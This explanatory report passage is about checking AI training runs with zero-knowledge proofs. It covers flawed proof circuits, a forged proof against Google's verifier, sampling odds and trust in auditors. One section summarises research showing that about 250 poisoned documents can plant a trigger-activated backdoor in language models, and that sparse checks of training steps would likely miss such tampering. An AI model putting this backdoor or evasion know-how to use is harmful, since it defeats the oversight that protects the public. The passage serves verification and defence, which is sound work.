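If a programmer leaves out one of the equations behind a proof, a false claim can satisfy all the others. Cryptographers call such a set of equations an under-constrained circuit.

The fixed-point division described earlier shows how this happens. To divide 2,700 by 1,000, the prover supplies a quotient and a remainder that satisfy:

2,700 = quotient × 1,000 + remainder

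Dividing 2,700 by 1,000 gives 2, remainder 700. But 0, remainder 2,700, also satisfies the equation 2,700 = 1,000 × quotient + remainder, so the circuit needs another rule that the remainder must be below 1,000. Without it, a developer could claim that a training step left a weight unchanged when it should have moved by two units, and the proof would pass. Tests with honest inputs would not expose the mistake, because an honest prover always supplies the right remainder.

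Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use succinct proofs, mostly from security audit reports between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 99 were in circuits, and 95 of those involved under-constrained circuits. The most common cause was a wrong translation of the program's logic into equations, which accounted for 34 cases. Another 25 came from missing limits on inputs.

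| Effect of the flaw | Cases |
|---|---|
| A false statement can pass | 124 |
| A true statement can fail | 14 |
| Secret information can leak | 3 |

These flaws mostly threatened the verifier, not the prover's secrets. The survey counts only flaws that someone found and reported, so it does not show how common they are. Many of the reports did not include a working attack. Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed criminal attack through such a flaw, but they note that an attack on a system that hides its inputs can be hard to detect afterwards.

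In 2026, proof-checking software published by Google accepted a false claim. Google's Quantum AI group had designed a quantum computation that could help break a widely used type of encryption. It kept the design secret and published a zero-knowledge proof of how few resources the computation needed. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm then forged a proof of even better figures, which the software accepted. According to the forged proof, the firm's design used none of the most resource-intensive operations, when it used about six million.

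The cryptography had worked, and the mistakes were in the program that Google ran inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine to count the operations. Google has since fixed them, and they did not affect its scientific claims. But the case is uncomfortably similar to Peigné and colleagues' design for overseeing training, in which a program inside a virtual machine would read a secret specification written by the developer and count its FLOP.

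Outside audits are the usual way to look for flaws in zero-knowledge proof software. Trail of Bits audited Longfellow, Google's library for zero-knowledge proofs, and published more than a dozen findings, at least one of them of high severity. Audits also found most of the flaws in Chaliasos and colleagues' survey, but no audit can show that no flaws remain.

Automated tools can search more inputs than a person can. *zkFuzz* (2025) presents one that looks for false claims a circuit accepts and true claims it rejects. Rejecting true claims also matters for oversight, because an honest developer that could not produce a valid proof would look guilty. *zkFuzz* describes earlier detection methods as limited and earlier definitions of these flaws as incomplete.

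Machine-checked circuits offer the strongest assurance. Engineers write down exactly what the equations should allow, prove that they allow nothing else, and have a small, well-tested program check every step of the proof. This would rule out mistakes like the missing limit on the remainder. It would not catch a wrongly described rule or flaws in the surrounding software, which accounted for 42 of the 141 flaws in the survey.

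Two rival states could each write a checking program from the same specification and require a proof from both programs. A forger would then need a flaw in each. Peigné and colleagues estimate that the proofs during a $100 million run would cost $326,000, so producing two sets would cost less than 1% of the budget.

### False steps too rare to find

Even a perfect program checks only the parts of a run that the auditor selects. If 1,000 steps in a run of a million are false, 1,000 random checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Raising the chance to 99% takes 4,605 checks. Other numbers of false steps give these odds:

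| False steps in a million | Chance of finding one with 1,000 checks | Chance with 4,605 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | Practically 100% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |
| 100 | 10% | 37% |
| 10 | 1% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

These figures assume that every check would expose a false step. At Peigné and colleagues' estimate of $14,000 per step, proving 4,605 complete steps would cost about $64 million.

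Whether a rare false step matters depends on the claim. Omitting 1,000 ordinary steps from a million-step run changes the total compute by 0.1%, which matters only if the run is extremely close to its limit. But far fewer steps can be enough to train a hidden behaviour into the model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 tampered documents to the training data, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. In separate fine-tuning experiments, a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused, and success again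 depended mainly on the number of tampered examples rather than their share of the data.

These experiments don't show whether 250 documents would be enough for a model a hundred times larger, and gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than covert sabotage. But they show why a small percentage is not necessarily safe. In a run of a million steps, 250 documents would appear in at most 250 steps, and 1,000 checks would have about a 22% chance of hitting at least one of them. Even then, the check would have to examine the right document in a batch of thousands.

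If the documents were in the committed dataset from the start, the developer would have trained exactly as promised, and every proof would correctly pass. Finding the documents would require examining the data, which raises the problem of labels again.

If every step were proved, catching a false one would no longer depend on which steps the auditor picks. Peigné and colleagues discuss such a version but do not consider it ready to use, and at $14,000 per step it would cost $14 billion for a million steps. It would be cheaper to concentrate checks on the short stages that shape behaviour most. If post-training takes 10,000 steps, 1,000 checks have a 10% chance of finding a single false one, compared with 0.1% in a run of a million steps. Testing the finished model also helps, although Souly and colleagues note that ordinary evaluations can miss a behaviour that appears only after a trigger.

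More checks also find more accidental hardware faults. A very large run is expected to have 100 to 1,000 silent errors. If each spoiled a different step in a run of a million steps, and the checks were thorough enough to notice, 1,000 checks would find at least one error in 10% to 63% of honest runs. Baker and colleagues recommend that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand more intrusive checks, a temporary halt or partial penalties.

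### Who vouches for the proof?

Ministers could watch a laptop accept a zero-knowledge proof, but they could not read the proof themselves. They would still depend on the people who wrote the statement, the program that checked it and the underlying software. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the law or treaty, that the program tests that statement, and that the developer used that version of the program. A regulator could ask its national safety institute to do this. Rival states would presumably each want their own specialists to do it.

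The oversight body would have to deal with flaws found later in the proof system. After a fix, proofs from the old version would be weaker evidence, and the developer might have to produce new ones. It could do so only if it had kept the weights, data and other secret records behind the original proofs, so an agreement would have to specify how long developers keep them.

Sceptics can fairly say that proofs only shift trust. Trail of Bits writes that zero-knowledge systems "redistribute trust" from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers. A minister may therefore have to rely on software that few people in the government understand instead of inspectors whose work is easy to picture. Peigné and colleagues reduce what the auditor must trust to one public program, the descriptions of its built-in operations and the underlying proof system, but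 the auditor must also trust their network taps. Their security analysis assumes that nobody compromises a tap and that the developer does not collude with whoever controls the tap's secret key.

One reply is that the other methods also depend on trust, often in people or companies that the other side cannot examine, such as inspectors and chip manufacturers. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that all sides can inspect computer code "down to the byte" and prove it correct for its purpose, which is impossible with a person. Harack cites a demonstration in which the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined examined code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. The demonstration used protected hardware, not zero-knowledge proofs, but both let the parties agree on the software before any secrets are involved.

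The Google case supports both arguments. A false proof passed verification, and nobody could have told it was false from the proof alone. Trail of Bits found the flaws only because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions for producing proofs, and Google could then fix the flaws. If a rival state just gives its word that a run stayed below a limit, outsiders have no program to examine or repair.

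Public software therefore seems the better basis for trust, provided that both sides have enough time and skilled people to try to break it before they rely on it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls for multilateral audits of software and hardware to build confidence that neither contains a back door. Countries without their own cryptographers could take part by choosing auditors from several states and asking them to publish their findings.
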